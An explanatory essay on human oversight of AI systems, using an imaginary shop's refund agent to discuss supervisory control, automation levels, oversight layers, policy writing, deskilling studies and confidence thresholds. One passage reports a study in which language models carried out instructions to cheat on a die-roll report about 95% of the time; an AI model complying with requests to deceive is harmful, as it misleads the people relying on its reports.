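# Human oversight of AI systems: specifying work, setting thresholds and deciding escalated cases

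## What does a person do when overseeing an AI system?

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong or looks about to. An overseer is a person with that job and the power to intervene. The practice is older than AI. Engineers were writing about people who supervise machines by the 1970s, and much of the vocabulary dates from then. AI has widened the range of work machines can take over, but people still have to say what the work should be, decide how sure the system must be before it acts alone, and rule on the cases that it hands over or that somebody disputes.

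An imaginary online shop lets an AI agent handle its refunds. An agent here is a program built on a language model that can take actions, such as paying out money, as well as write text. A customer writes that her lamp arrived in pieces. The agent reads her message, looks up the order and the courier's record, compares the claim with the shop's refund policy, and scores its confidence that the shop owes her the money. If the score is high enough, it pays. If the policy plainly rules the claim out, for example because she bought the lamp three years ago, it refuses. It passes all other claims to a person.

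Four people work with this agent. A policy writer drafts the refund policy, which serves as the agent's specification, the written statement of what it should do and how the shop will judge its work. A manager sets the threshold, which is how confident the agent must be to pay a refund on its own. A reviewer decides escalations, the cases the agent refers to a person. A senior reviewer reconsiders decisions that customers appeal. Most refunds go through without any of these people looking at them, so it isn't obvious which of them oversee the agent, or in what sense.

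### Supervisory control

An early answer comes from Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer who worked in the 1970s on undersea vehicles and mechanical arms that people operated remotely. Nobody could yet build a robot that would do a one-off undersea job by itself, and failures were expensive. Steering every movement by hand also works badly when signals take time to travel. Instead, the person gave an instruction, a computer near the machinery carried it out and corrected its own small errors, and the results came back to the person. This is called supervisory control, which Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically.

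In *Human Supervisory Control of Automation* (2021), Sheridan compares the supervisor to a manager with human staff and splits the job into five steps, done in sequence: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. At the shop, planning means deciding what refunds are for and how much fraud the shop will accept to keep honest customers happy. Teaching means turning those decisions into a written policy and a threshold the agent can use. Monitoring means watching the results, intervening means overruling a bad decision or halting the agent, and learning means deciding what to change next time.

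One operator on a ship could do all five steps, but the shop has split them among four people. The reviewer who sees the agent's mistakes every day can't rewrite the policy that causes them, so the fifth step happens only if she tells the policy writer.

*The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction*, a book chapter, describes supervisory control as working through a "talented assistant". It treats monitoring as the operator's main task because she has to work out what state the system is in and whether it needs her intervention before she can decide whether to help.

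### Levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) also gives a ten-level scale of how much of a job the computer takes over. At level one, the person does everything up to handing the task over for execution. At level two, the computer helps by listing options, and at level three it recommends one. At level five, it picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time, and at level seven it acts and then reports what it did. At level ten, it decides whether to act and whether to tell anybody.

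The refund agent works at two levels on this scale. Above the threshold it works at about level seven, since it pays and then logs the payment. On an escalated claim it is nearer level three, because it can recommend a decision but the reviewer does what she thinks is right. So when the manager lowers the threshold, some claims move from level three to level seven without any change to the agent.

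A single scale doesn't show which parts of a task the machine performs. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four functions that can each be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. When an agent escalates a refund, the reviewer selects the decision, but the agent has already acquired and analysed the information. If it missed the courier's photograph of the crushed box, she may never learn that the photograph exists, and she will decide without it despite having full authority over the case. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can give the operator new coordination work.

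Regulators adopted such scales. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, includes a table of automation levels from high to low. Under the same chapter, an automated system should keep its user informed of its mode, its intent and any failure, which matters because a high level of automation is of little use to a supervisor who can't see which level the system is at.

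### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Outside engineering, people mostly use a cruder vocabulary. A human is "in the loop" if nothing happens until she acts, "on the loop" if the system runs by itself while she watches and can stop it, and "off the loop" if nobody does either. In debates about autonomous weapons, a person in the loop must start the attack, and a person on the loop can abort it. The shop's reviewer is in the loop on escalated claims. For automatic payments, the shop can at most have someone on the loop, and only if that person is actually watching and able to halt the agent.

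*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) counts anyone involved in a particular decision as "in the loop", including many people whom others would describe as "on the loop". The three American law professors chose this definition because it matches how lawmakers tend to think, but they go on to argue that it is misleading.

Being in the loop doesn't require a person to be good at the job, or even able to do it. Someone who approves everything without reading it is still in the loop. Whether a person is in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. In their example of a lift, no human has been in the loop since buildings got rid of lift operators if the task is only moving the car to the requested floor, but every passenger is in it if the task includes choosing the floor. Similarly, nobody is in the loop for a single automatic refund, but the loop for a month of refunds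 includes the policy writer and the manager, who probably affect more customers than the reviewer does.

The choice of loop can determine who comes under legal scrutiny. Crootof and colleagues cite the International Committee of the Red Cross, which proposed to define autonomous weapons by their autonomy in selecting and attacking targets. That definition leaves out the people who build and run software that only recommends targets, although a recommendation can also lead to a death.

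*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes a similar criticism from a computer science perspective. The term "human in the loop" covers set-ups that differ in design and in how they fail, and the failures are often outside the person's control. The paper argues that UK and EU law focuses on set-ups that may not achieve the law's aims.

### Layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (March 2026) gives a more complete description, drawing on a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. Gaube, Langer and colleagues wrote it partly in response to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems but doesn't settle what that involves in practice.

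They define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an acceptable level. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, somebody has to hold the role, with training and a place in the organisation. A warehouse worker who happens to notice a strange refund isn't an overseer.

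The framework separates the task from its oversight and divides the oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, the overseer can stop or correct single outputs before they do damage. In systemic oversight, the overseer looks at many cases together and changes the system, the task or the organisation, for example by retraining a model whose accuracy has drifted. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. The shop has nobody for compliance oversight yet, so it needs a fifth person.

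| Role at the shop | What the person watches | What the person can change | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Claims that the agent passes up | The outcome of one claim | Real-time |
| Senior reviewer | Decisions that customers contest | The outcome of one claim, afterwards | Closest to real-time |
| Manager | Errors and costs over weeks | The threshold | Systemic |
| Policy writer | Kinds of claim that keep going wrong | The policy | Systemic |
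| Compliance officer | Complaints, consumer law, contracts | Can order a correction or a halt | Compliance |

Two of these placements are debatable. The senior reviewer handles single cases, as real-time overseers do, but the real-time layer is supposed to act before the harm, and a customer may have gone weeks without her money by the time the reviewer sees her appeal. The policy writer is setting up the task when she drafts the first version of the policy, before the agent has handled any claims. She becomes an overseer when she watches what the policy does and revises it.

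The layers describe roles, and one person can hold several. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system, overrides a wrong reading for one patient, and also reports that the same kind of error keeps happening. The report matters as much as the correction, because only oversight at the systemic layer can prevent more errors of that kind.

In every layer, the overseer repeats the same four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available to the overseer, she notices it, and she interprets it correctly. Crootof and colleagues recount the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John McCain*, which killed ten sailors. The ship's display showed which station controlled the steering, but the type was so small that neither of two helmsmen realised the wrong station was steering. To intervene,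 the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action has to be possible at that moment without unacceptable consequences. A reviewer who may reverse any refund, but whose employer counts how many claims she closes an hour, has little time or incentive to use that authority.

### What counts as effective

"Effective" can mean more or less, and Gaube and colleagues set out three standards of rising difficulty.

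The lowest is handover, in which the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. She must understand the situation she is inheriting as well as take control of it. Crootof and colleagues report that US road-safety investigators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact. The drivers were formally in charge but could do nothing. The shop's reviewer has more time, but she also gets a poor handover if an escalated claim reaches her with no record of what the agent checked.

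Error detection is more demanding. The system gives no signal that it has failed, so the overseer has to spot a wrong output that looks like all the others. Whether she can depends partly on her and partly on the error. If the system refunds someone who lied convincingly about a broken lamp, the file may show no trace of the error.

Synergy is the most demanding standard. The overseer must correct enough wrong outputs, and leave enough right ones alone, that person and system together do better than either would separately. Suppose the agent decides 100 claims and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer checks them all and reverses 6 of the wrong decisions, but also 8 of the right ones. Counting only the errors she caught would make her review look successful, even though it raised the number of wrong decisions from 10 to 12.

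### Why put a person there at all?

Gaube and colleagues measure oversight by the harm it prevents. Organisations also put a person into a decision for other reasons, and Crootof and colleagues list nine of them.

The most familiar role for a person overseeing an AI system is correcting its decisions. The person may fix plain mistakes, adjust a sound general rule to an unusual case, or counter a bias in the system. MIDAS, which Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect benefit fraud, is a cautionary example. It flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds when they didn't answer. A later audit found that 93% of its fully automatic fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewer was involved. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and a 44% error rate is still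 too high for the review to be much of a safeguard.

A person can also provide resilience, as a pilot does by taking over from a failing autopilot. Another role is to justify a decision by giving reasons for it. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw a decision as less legitimate the more AI took part in it, although where the data came from mattered far more to them. A related role is to protect dignity, on the view that a person facing a serious decision should have another person consider her case. This matters a good deal in criminal sentencing, but not at all when an automated defence system shoots down a missile.

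The remaining purposes have less to do with the quality of the decision. A person may be there for accountability, so that someone answers for the outcome, and she may be blamed for things she could not have prevented. She may be there to slow the process down, for example if a rule required a human to approve each high-speed trade. She may act as an interface, turning a customer's story into something the system can process. She may be there to keep her job (a "warm body"), or as a stand-in, visible proof that something has been done about the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect this last role is very common.

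These purposes require different powers. To correct errors, a person must be able to change the result. To justify a decision honestly, she needs to see how the system reached it, but she doesn't need to be able to change it. To take the blame, she only has to be present. For example, a shop could hire a reviewer who explains refusals accurately but can't reverse them. Customers would get the reasons they want, but the reviewer wouldn't correct any errors.

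The purposes also compete for the reviewer's time. If the shop wants fewer errors, she should check the claims the agent most likely got wrong, even though many of those customers will never know she exists. She should instead spend her time on upset customers if the shop wants people to feel heard, whether or not the agent was right about them. A profession can also claim that its members are there to catch the machine's mistakes when the real purpose is to protect their jobs. If they add more mistakes than they catch, protecting those jobs harms the people whose cases they review.

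Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers who require a human in an AI system to state which role that person should fill. Failing that, they want lawmakers to make the system's designers state the role, and to fine designers who refuse or misdescribe it. They don't expect many designers to admit that they hired someone to take the blame.

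## What changes when people specify work instead of doing it?

Before the shop had an agent, its clerks read and decided each claim. They used common sense on odd cases, and nobody had to write it down. Now that the agent decides most claims, the shop has to put that judgement into the specification. This can contain a written policy, example claims with the right answers, and tests that check the agent's decisions (for instance, that it never pays out more than the customer spent).

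A clerk who misreads a claim wrongs one customer, whereas a badly worded sentence in the policy leads the shop to wrong every customer it applies to until somebody notices. But the shop can then fix the sentence once instead of retraining forty clerks.

### Revising a policy against examples

Content moderation, the job of deciding which posts a website should remove, shows the change. Websites have long employed people to sort posts, with help from classifiers, which are programs that put content into categories. Traditionally, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), people label thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier learns whatever pattern separates the posts labelled unsafe from the rest. The classifier never receives the policy itself, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes.

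OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a way of working from the text instead:

1. Experts write a policy.
2. They choose a small number of examples and label them according to the policy. OpenAI calls this the "golden set".
3. GPT-4, the company's best model at the time, reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
4. The experts look at the examples where their label and the model's differ, and ask the model for its reasons.
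5. They clarify the wording that caused the confusion and go back to step 3, until they are satisfied with the policy.

The company can then apply the finished policy to everything people post, either with GPT-4 or with a smaller, cheaper model trained on GPT-4's labels.

Most of the human judgement goes into the fourth step. Suppose a policy forbids "insults aimed at another user", and the model flags a post that the experts had labelled harmless, in which someone calls an old friend an idiot. The model may have misread a clear rule. The policy may have no exception for teasing, and the experts may have supplied one without noticing. Or the experts may have been wrong, because a stranger reading the post can't tell teasing from abuse. The disagreement alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so somebody has to decide what the website should allow and write it into the policy.

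Experts who keep revising a policy until the model agrees with them on fifty examples may end up with a policy that fits those examples but works poorly on others. A careful team would set aside some labelled examples and use them only for a final check.

OpenAI claimed that the method cut the time for a policy change from months to hours. According to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*, the model labeled content about as well as lightly trained moderators in OpenAI's test, but well-trained moderators did better in every area, often only slightly.

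### Policies that a model reads and policies that it learns

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of free models built for this kind of labelling. Each model takes a policy and a piece of content, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A gaming forum could write a policy on posts about cheating, and a review site could write one on fake reviews. Because the model reads the policy each time it runs, a developer can change the rules by editing the text. OpenAI uses a similar tool internally, and often launches a new product under strict policies that it adjusts as it learns the risks.

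A developer can also use a policy that someone else wrote. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced policies for protecting teenagers, formatted as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. Using them saves work, but the developer also adopts OpenAI's view of what is suitable for teenagers.

Labelled examples are still useful even when a model can work from a written policy. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, its model for applying written policies, which is also slow and expensive to run on everything. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the results of OpenAI's hardest test, in which the model had to apply several policies at once and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the experts' labels under all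 of them. The larger version was correct 46.3% of the time and OpenAI's internal tool 52.2%. Because an error on one policy makes the whole answer wrong, accuracy on individual policies can be higher than these figures.

The same report warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that aren't in the policy it is supposed to apply. A policy writer who uses the method above and relies on the model's explanation may therefore rewrite a sentence that had nothing to do with the error.

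Companies also use written specifications to train models. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles called a constitution, and the developers train it on the results. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" teaches a model the text of the company's safety policies and trains it to reason about them. A rubric is usually narrower. It lists what a good answer to a particular task should contain, with points for each item, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. The shop's rubric might give two points for applying the right clause, one for telling the customer how to appeal, and minus three for promising money that nobody has approved. Whoever sets these points decides how bad a false promise is compared with an unhelpful reply.

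Training a model on a policy makes the policy harder to correct. The shop can fix a bad line that its agent reads at run time by deleting it the same day, but if the model was trained on that line, deleting it changes nothing until someone trains the model again.

### Directing a coding agent

People often specify work less formally than this, by typing a request, looking at what comes back, and typing another. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 such sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect privacy, a model rather than a person read the transcripts. It listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write),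 and attributed each to the user or to Claude.

On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led Claude to take around ten actions. The number of actions per prompt rose to about sixteen when Claude also made most of the planning decisions.

The model also rated each user's apparent expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, which needn't include programming. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert because she can state exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notices when it mishandles an unusual case at the end of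 the month.

Each prompt from an expert led to about twelve actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. Experts also succeeded more often. A session counted as a "verified success" if the user seemed to have achieved their aim and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be nearly as good as mastery. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else.

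Working as a programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

The comparison controls for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and the user's broad occupation. But the expertise and success scores both come from the same transcript, a problem these controls can't remove. If Claude rarely has to correct a user, she will look more expert and her session will also tend to look more successful. Anthropic couldn't see whether anybody used the code afterward, and it left out automated runs with no person involved. I expect the direction of the result to hold up, but not the exact gap.

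### What a vague instruction leaves unsaid

An expert's precise instructions get better results. They also commit her to something in writing, and not everyone wants that.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a standard test of honesty. Participants privately roll a die ten times and report the results, earning from one US cent for a reported one to six cents for a reported six. They can easily earn more by lying. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or have a machine report for them in one of three ways.

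| How the participant gave the report | What the participant had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Report each roll | About 95% |
| Through rules | State which number the machine should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Through examples | Choose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Through a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

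In a second study of 801 people, participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were much the same.

Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the die shows one, report six" can't avoid seeing the dishonesty. Someone who turns a dial towards profit has asked for the same thing without stating the rule, and can tell herself that the machine worked out the details. The pattern largely fits this explanation, but the explanation is much less well established than the effect of the dial. Honesty also fell when people had to write out explicit rules, which the researchers hadn't expected. In a working-paper version of the study, they also report asking participants about their moral emotions afterwards and finding no clear interpretation of the answers.

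The measure is a little strict for people who used the dial, since it counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, and one notch towards profit may not have felt like a lie. The main findings held when the researchers relabelled the dial and when they measured honesty by the size of the reported rolls. But at most sixty cents was at stake, and a manager who could lose her job might be more or less honest than the participants were.

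Instructions in plain English produced results closer to those from rules than to those from the dial. When 390 people wrote free instructions, about a quarter asked for some cheating by their own account, and they didn't ask it of machines significantly more than of human agents. When told to cheat fully, human agents complied about 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money, while the language models complied about 95% of the time. Those models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all long since overtaken, and newer ones may refuse more or less often. But a human clerk might refuse an instruction, and that has always been a safeguard that nobody had to write into the specification.

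The shop manager probably wouldn't write "refuse claims for broken goods unless the customer complains twice", because it looks terrible in writing. But she could easily tell the agent to cut refund costs by a fifth, and the agent might find the same rule for her. Köbis and colleagues advise against interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret an instruction. They also want people to keep the option of not delegating. Of the warnings they tested on the models, an explicit ban on the specific lie, added to the end of the user's instructions, worked best.

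### Rulings that amend the policy

Vague goals hide decisions, and nobody can write enough detailed rules to settle them all in advance. Suppose the shop refunds any item that "arrives damaged". A customer's lamp arrives looking perfect, but the glass shatters the first time she switches it on. The policy writer never thought about this case, so the agent can't tell from the policy whether the lamp counts as damaged on arrival.

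The reviewer has to decide the lamp claim, and her decision sets a small piece of policy because it determines whether the shop or its customers pay for hidden faults. Once the policy writer learns of the decision and the reason for it, she can add a clause about faults that appear on first use and put the lamp claim in the reference set with the reviewer's decision. She should also rerun the old examples, because a new clause can change the outcome of claims the agent used to get right.

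The new clause will have its own hard cases, such as whether "first use" covers a lamp that sat in its box for eight months. A policy that was good enough when she wrote it can also become outdated. For example, requiring a photograph of the damage made more sense before anyone could generate a convincing one in seconds.

OpenAI suggested in 2023 that moderators freed from routine labelling should spend their time on the complex cases most useful for improving the policy. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives reason to doubt that they will do this well. Bainbridge pointed out that operating procedures can't cover every possibility, so the operator has to fill the gaps. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in a system to provide intelligence.

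### Skills that the work used to maintain

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote mainly about industrial plants, argued that designers often see the operator as unreliable and try to get rid of him. But they leave him the tasks they can't work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. He has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from the automation and monitoring it are both harder than they sound. Operators usually take over when something is already wrong with the plant, so they need more skill than usual, but their physical skills have faded without practice. They may overcorrect, make the process oscillate, and then be unable to tell whether the fault lies in the plant or in their own control of it. Their knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and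 seeing what happens, which a classroom can't replace. Monitoring is hard because even a motivated person can't keep a close watch for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes.

The most worrying point in Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) is that later operators would never acquire the skills that the first automated plants depended on. The people who supervised those plants had once run them by hand. The most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because people rarely have to step in and so get little practice.

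Anthropic found that people who understand a task direct an AI agent better, and most people gain that understanding by doing the task. The shop's policy writer used to be a clerk and has read thousands of claims, but her successor may have read only the unusual ones that the agent escalated.

Bainbridge's argument is convincing, but it leaves largely open how fast skills fade in experienced professionals, and by how much. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctor's performance is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen raised the rate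 by about eight percentage points across twenty earlier randomised trials.

Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 and switched it on for some days and off for others, so researchers could see how doctors who had got used to it performed without it. They compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unassisted examinations from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the nineteen doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in practice for an average of almost 28 years.

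Bainbridge would have predicted this, but the study can't show that the AI caused it. The researchers didn't randomise the two periods, so anything else that changed that winter could have played a part. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change, so the growths that doctors missed may mainly have been less dangerous ones. The rate fell at all four centres, but The Hospitalist reports that the size of the fall varied greatly.

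Three months also seems a very short time to lose a skill built up over decades. I find it easier to believe that the doctors' attention changed. Someone used to seeing a box around each suspicious spot may look less hard when there are no boxes. That would still be bad for patients, but it might be quicker to reverse.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling and treated the Polish result as an early signal. In June 2026, a Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did not find this effect. It followed thirteen doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost it. The trial measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.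 Among experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, that final figure was no real change from the start.

The Norwegian trial was larger and planned in advance, but it doesn't refute the Polish study. Its measure would miss a decline in spotting very small growths, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The AI also didn't help the experienced doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it. Together, the two studies make a large, general loss of skill look less likely than the Polish figures alone suggested, but a smaller loss remains quite possible. Neither study provides much evidence about the kind of judgement the policy writer needs.

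Most of the proposed remedies involve practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if that idea is "laughable". A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted the training to teach general problem-solving strategies instead of set responses. Budzyń and colleagues suggest research on AI that explains its answers and on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept the AI's answer, for example by committing to their own first. Neither colonoscopy study tested any of these remedies.

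A shop could try having the policy writer and the reviewers each decide twenty ordinary claims a week from the original documents, writing down their own answers before seeing the agent's. They would stay familiar with ordinary customers, and every disagreement would be a candidate for the reference set.

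## How sure should a system be before it acts alone?

However good the shop's policy is, the agent will be unsure about some claims, so the manager has to choose how confident it must be to act alone. She could pick a number that sounds careful, such as 90%, or calculate the threshold from the costs of mistakes and reviews. The calculated threshold depends on the size of the refund and how good the reviewers are.

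### Deriving the threshold

The calculation needs four quantities:

- p is the probability that the agent's action is right.
- L is the loss if the action is wrong.
- r is the cost of a review, including the cost of the delay.
- h is the chance that the case still ends wrong after review.

An agent that acts alone is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting alone costs (1 − p)L on average. A review costs r every time, and some reviewed cases go wrong anyway, so review costs r + hL on average. Acting alone is cheaper when

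(1 − p)L < r + hL

Dividing both sides by L and rearranging gives the threshold:

p > 1 − h − r/L

The agent can act alone even if its error rate is slightly higher than the reviewer's. The difference can be at most r/L, where r is the cost of a review and L is the loss from an error.

Suppose a review costs $5 and reviewers get 2% of claims wrong, so r = $5 and h = 0.02. If the agent wrongly pays a $200 claim, the shop loses $200, and the threshold is 1 − 0.02 − 5/200 = 0.955. When the agent is 93% sure that such a claim should be paid, paying it loses the shop $14 on average (7% of $200), while a review costs $9 ($5 plus 2% of $200), so a reviewer should see it. At 97%, the average loss from paying falls to $6, so the agent should pay. This assumes that the agent is right 97% of the time when it reports 97%, and someone has to check that it is.

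The same sum gives very different thresholds for cheap and expensive goods, and for different reviewers:

| Reviewers | Threshold if a mistake costs $20 | $200 | $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 a review, 2% wrong | 0.73 | 0.955 | 0.9775 |
| Worse: $5 a review, 10% wrong | 0.65 | 0.875 | 0.8975 |
| Slower: $15 a review, 2% wrong | 0.23 | 0.905 | 0.9725 |
| Worse and slower: $15 a review, 10% wrong | 0.15 | 0.825 | 0.8925 |

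The price of a review strongly affects the threshold for small claims but barely changes it for large ones. On a $2,000 claim, tripling the price lowers the threshold by half a percentage point, while having reviewers who are wrong 10% of the time lowers it by eight points. A manager concerned about large claims should therefore find out how often her reviewers are wrong before she looks at what they cost.

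A threshold of 0.23 has the agent paying claims that are probably invalid, which makes sense only if its sole alternative is a $15 review. In practice, the agent can also refuse a claim. If wrongly refusing costs as much as wrongly paying, an agent that picks the likelier answer is wrong at most half the time. Its errors then cost at most $10 per claim on average, so a $15 review isn't worth the money.

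The formula correctly lowers every threshold when reviewers are worse or slower, because there is less point in asking someone who is often mistaken or takes a week to answer. But the shop largely chooses how good and how fast its reviewers are. If it dismisses half of them, delays will grow, the formula will lower the thresholds, fewer cases will go to review, and the smaller team will look big enough. Before lowering the threshold to suit her current team, the manager should work out how much a better team would save.

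### Rejecting, asking and acting

The idea of a machine that declines to answer is much older than language models. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, which poor printing and noise in the equipment could make hard to recognise. He weighted each possible outcome by its consequences and worked out which system would have the lowest expected risk. This system names the most probable character if that probability is high enough, and otherwise rejects the character.

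*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces research on such "reject options" to Chow's later paper (1970) on the trade-off between accuracy and the rejection rate. In the usual version, an error carries a loss of 1 and a rejection carries a constant loss c, so the machine should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. This is the refund threshold with a perfect reviewer, where h is zero and c is r/L.

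Chow also considered the goal of making as few errors as possible for a given rejection rate. A shop does something similar if its reviewers can handle 300 claims a day and it sends them the 300 that the agent is least sure of. This is easy to run, but it doesn't show whether each review is worth its cost. If the agent is 99% sure of the 300th claim, worth $200, the shop spends $5 on a review to avoid an average loss of at most $2.

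Chow's machine could answer or reject. In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, added the option of asking. He worked at Microsoft on LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could open her calendar and fill in an appointment, ask her whether she wanted one, or do nothing. Horvitz gave each combination of action and wish a utility, a number for how good the result is, and had the program choose the action with the highest average utility. Some made-up utilities show how this works:

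| What the program does | She wants an appointment | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | 1 | 0 |
| Asks | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Does nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

If p is now the probability that she wants an appointment, acting has an average utility of p, asking has 0.8, and doing nothing has 0.2p + (1 − p), or 1 − 0.8p. The program should therefore do nothing when p is below 0.25, act when p is above 0.8, and ask when p is in between.

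Both thresholds depend on the circumstances. On a big screen, an unwanted calendar is less of a nuisance. If that raises the utility of acting wrongly from 0 to 0.5, the program should act at a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.8. If the user is in a hurry, leaving her without an appointment she wants is worse, so the program should start asking at a lower probability.

The refund agent also needs two thresholds, one for paying and one for refusing. Suppose that wrongly refusing a $200 claim costs $400, because the customer complains and never comes back. If the shop prices a reviewer's mistakes at $400 too, then by the formula the agent should refuse alone only when it is at least 96.75% sure that the claim is invalid, which means the chance that it is valid is at most 3.25%. The agent should pay alone when that chance is above 95.5%, and escalate the claims in between.

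LookOut also let users type in the two thresholds directly. Horvitz pointed out that anyone who does this is still assuming some set of utilities, even if they haven't thought about them. If the shop's manager sets a threshold of 0.95 for every claim, with $5 reviews and reviewers who are wrong 2% of the time, she is treating every wrong refund as a loss of about $167. Her threshold is therefore too high for a $20 lamp and too low for a $2,000 sofa.

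### When to flag a possible harm

Some systems look for signs of harm instead of deciding what to do. Suppose the shop runs a separate fraud detector, and let q be the probability that a claim is fraudulent. Flagging an honest claim is a false alarm and costs C_FA. Letting a fraudulent one through is a miss and costs C_M. Flagging costs (1 − q)C_FA on average and staying silent costs qC_M, so the detector should flag a claim when

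q > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

Ling and Sheng (2008) derive this rule in a general form in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*. If a false alarm costs $10 and a miss costs $190, the threshold is 10/(10 + 190), or a 5% chance of fraud. The detector should flag a claim that is 94% likely to be honest, because ignoring it has an expected cost of $11.40 and flagging it has an expected cost of $9.40.

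Ordinary classifiers use a threshold of 0.5 by default, which is right only if both kinds of error are equally serious. These classifiers do especially badly when the harm is rare. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, a classifier built for accuracy may learn to label every claim honest, which would make it 99% accurate but catch no fraud.

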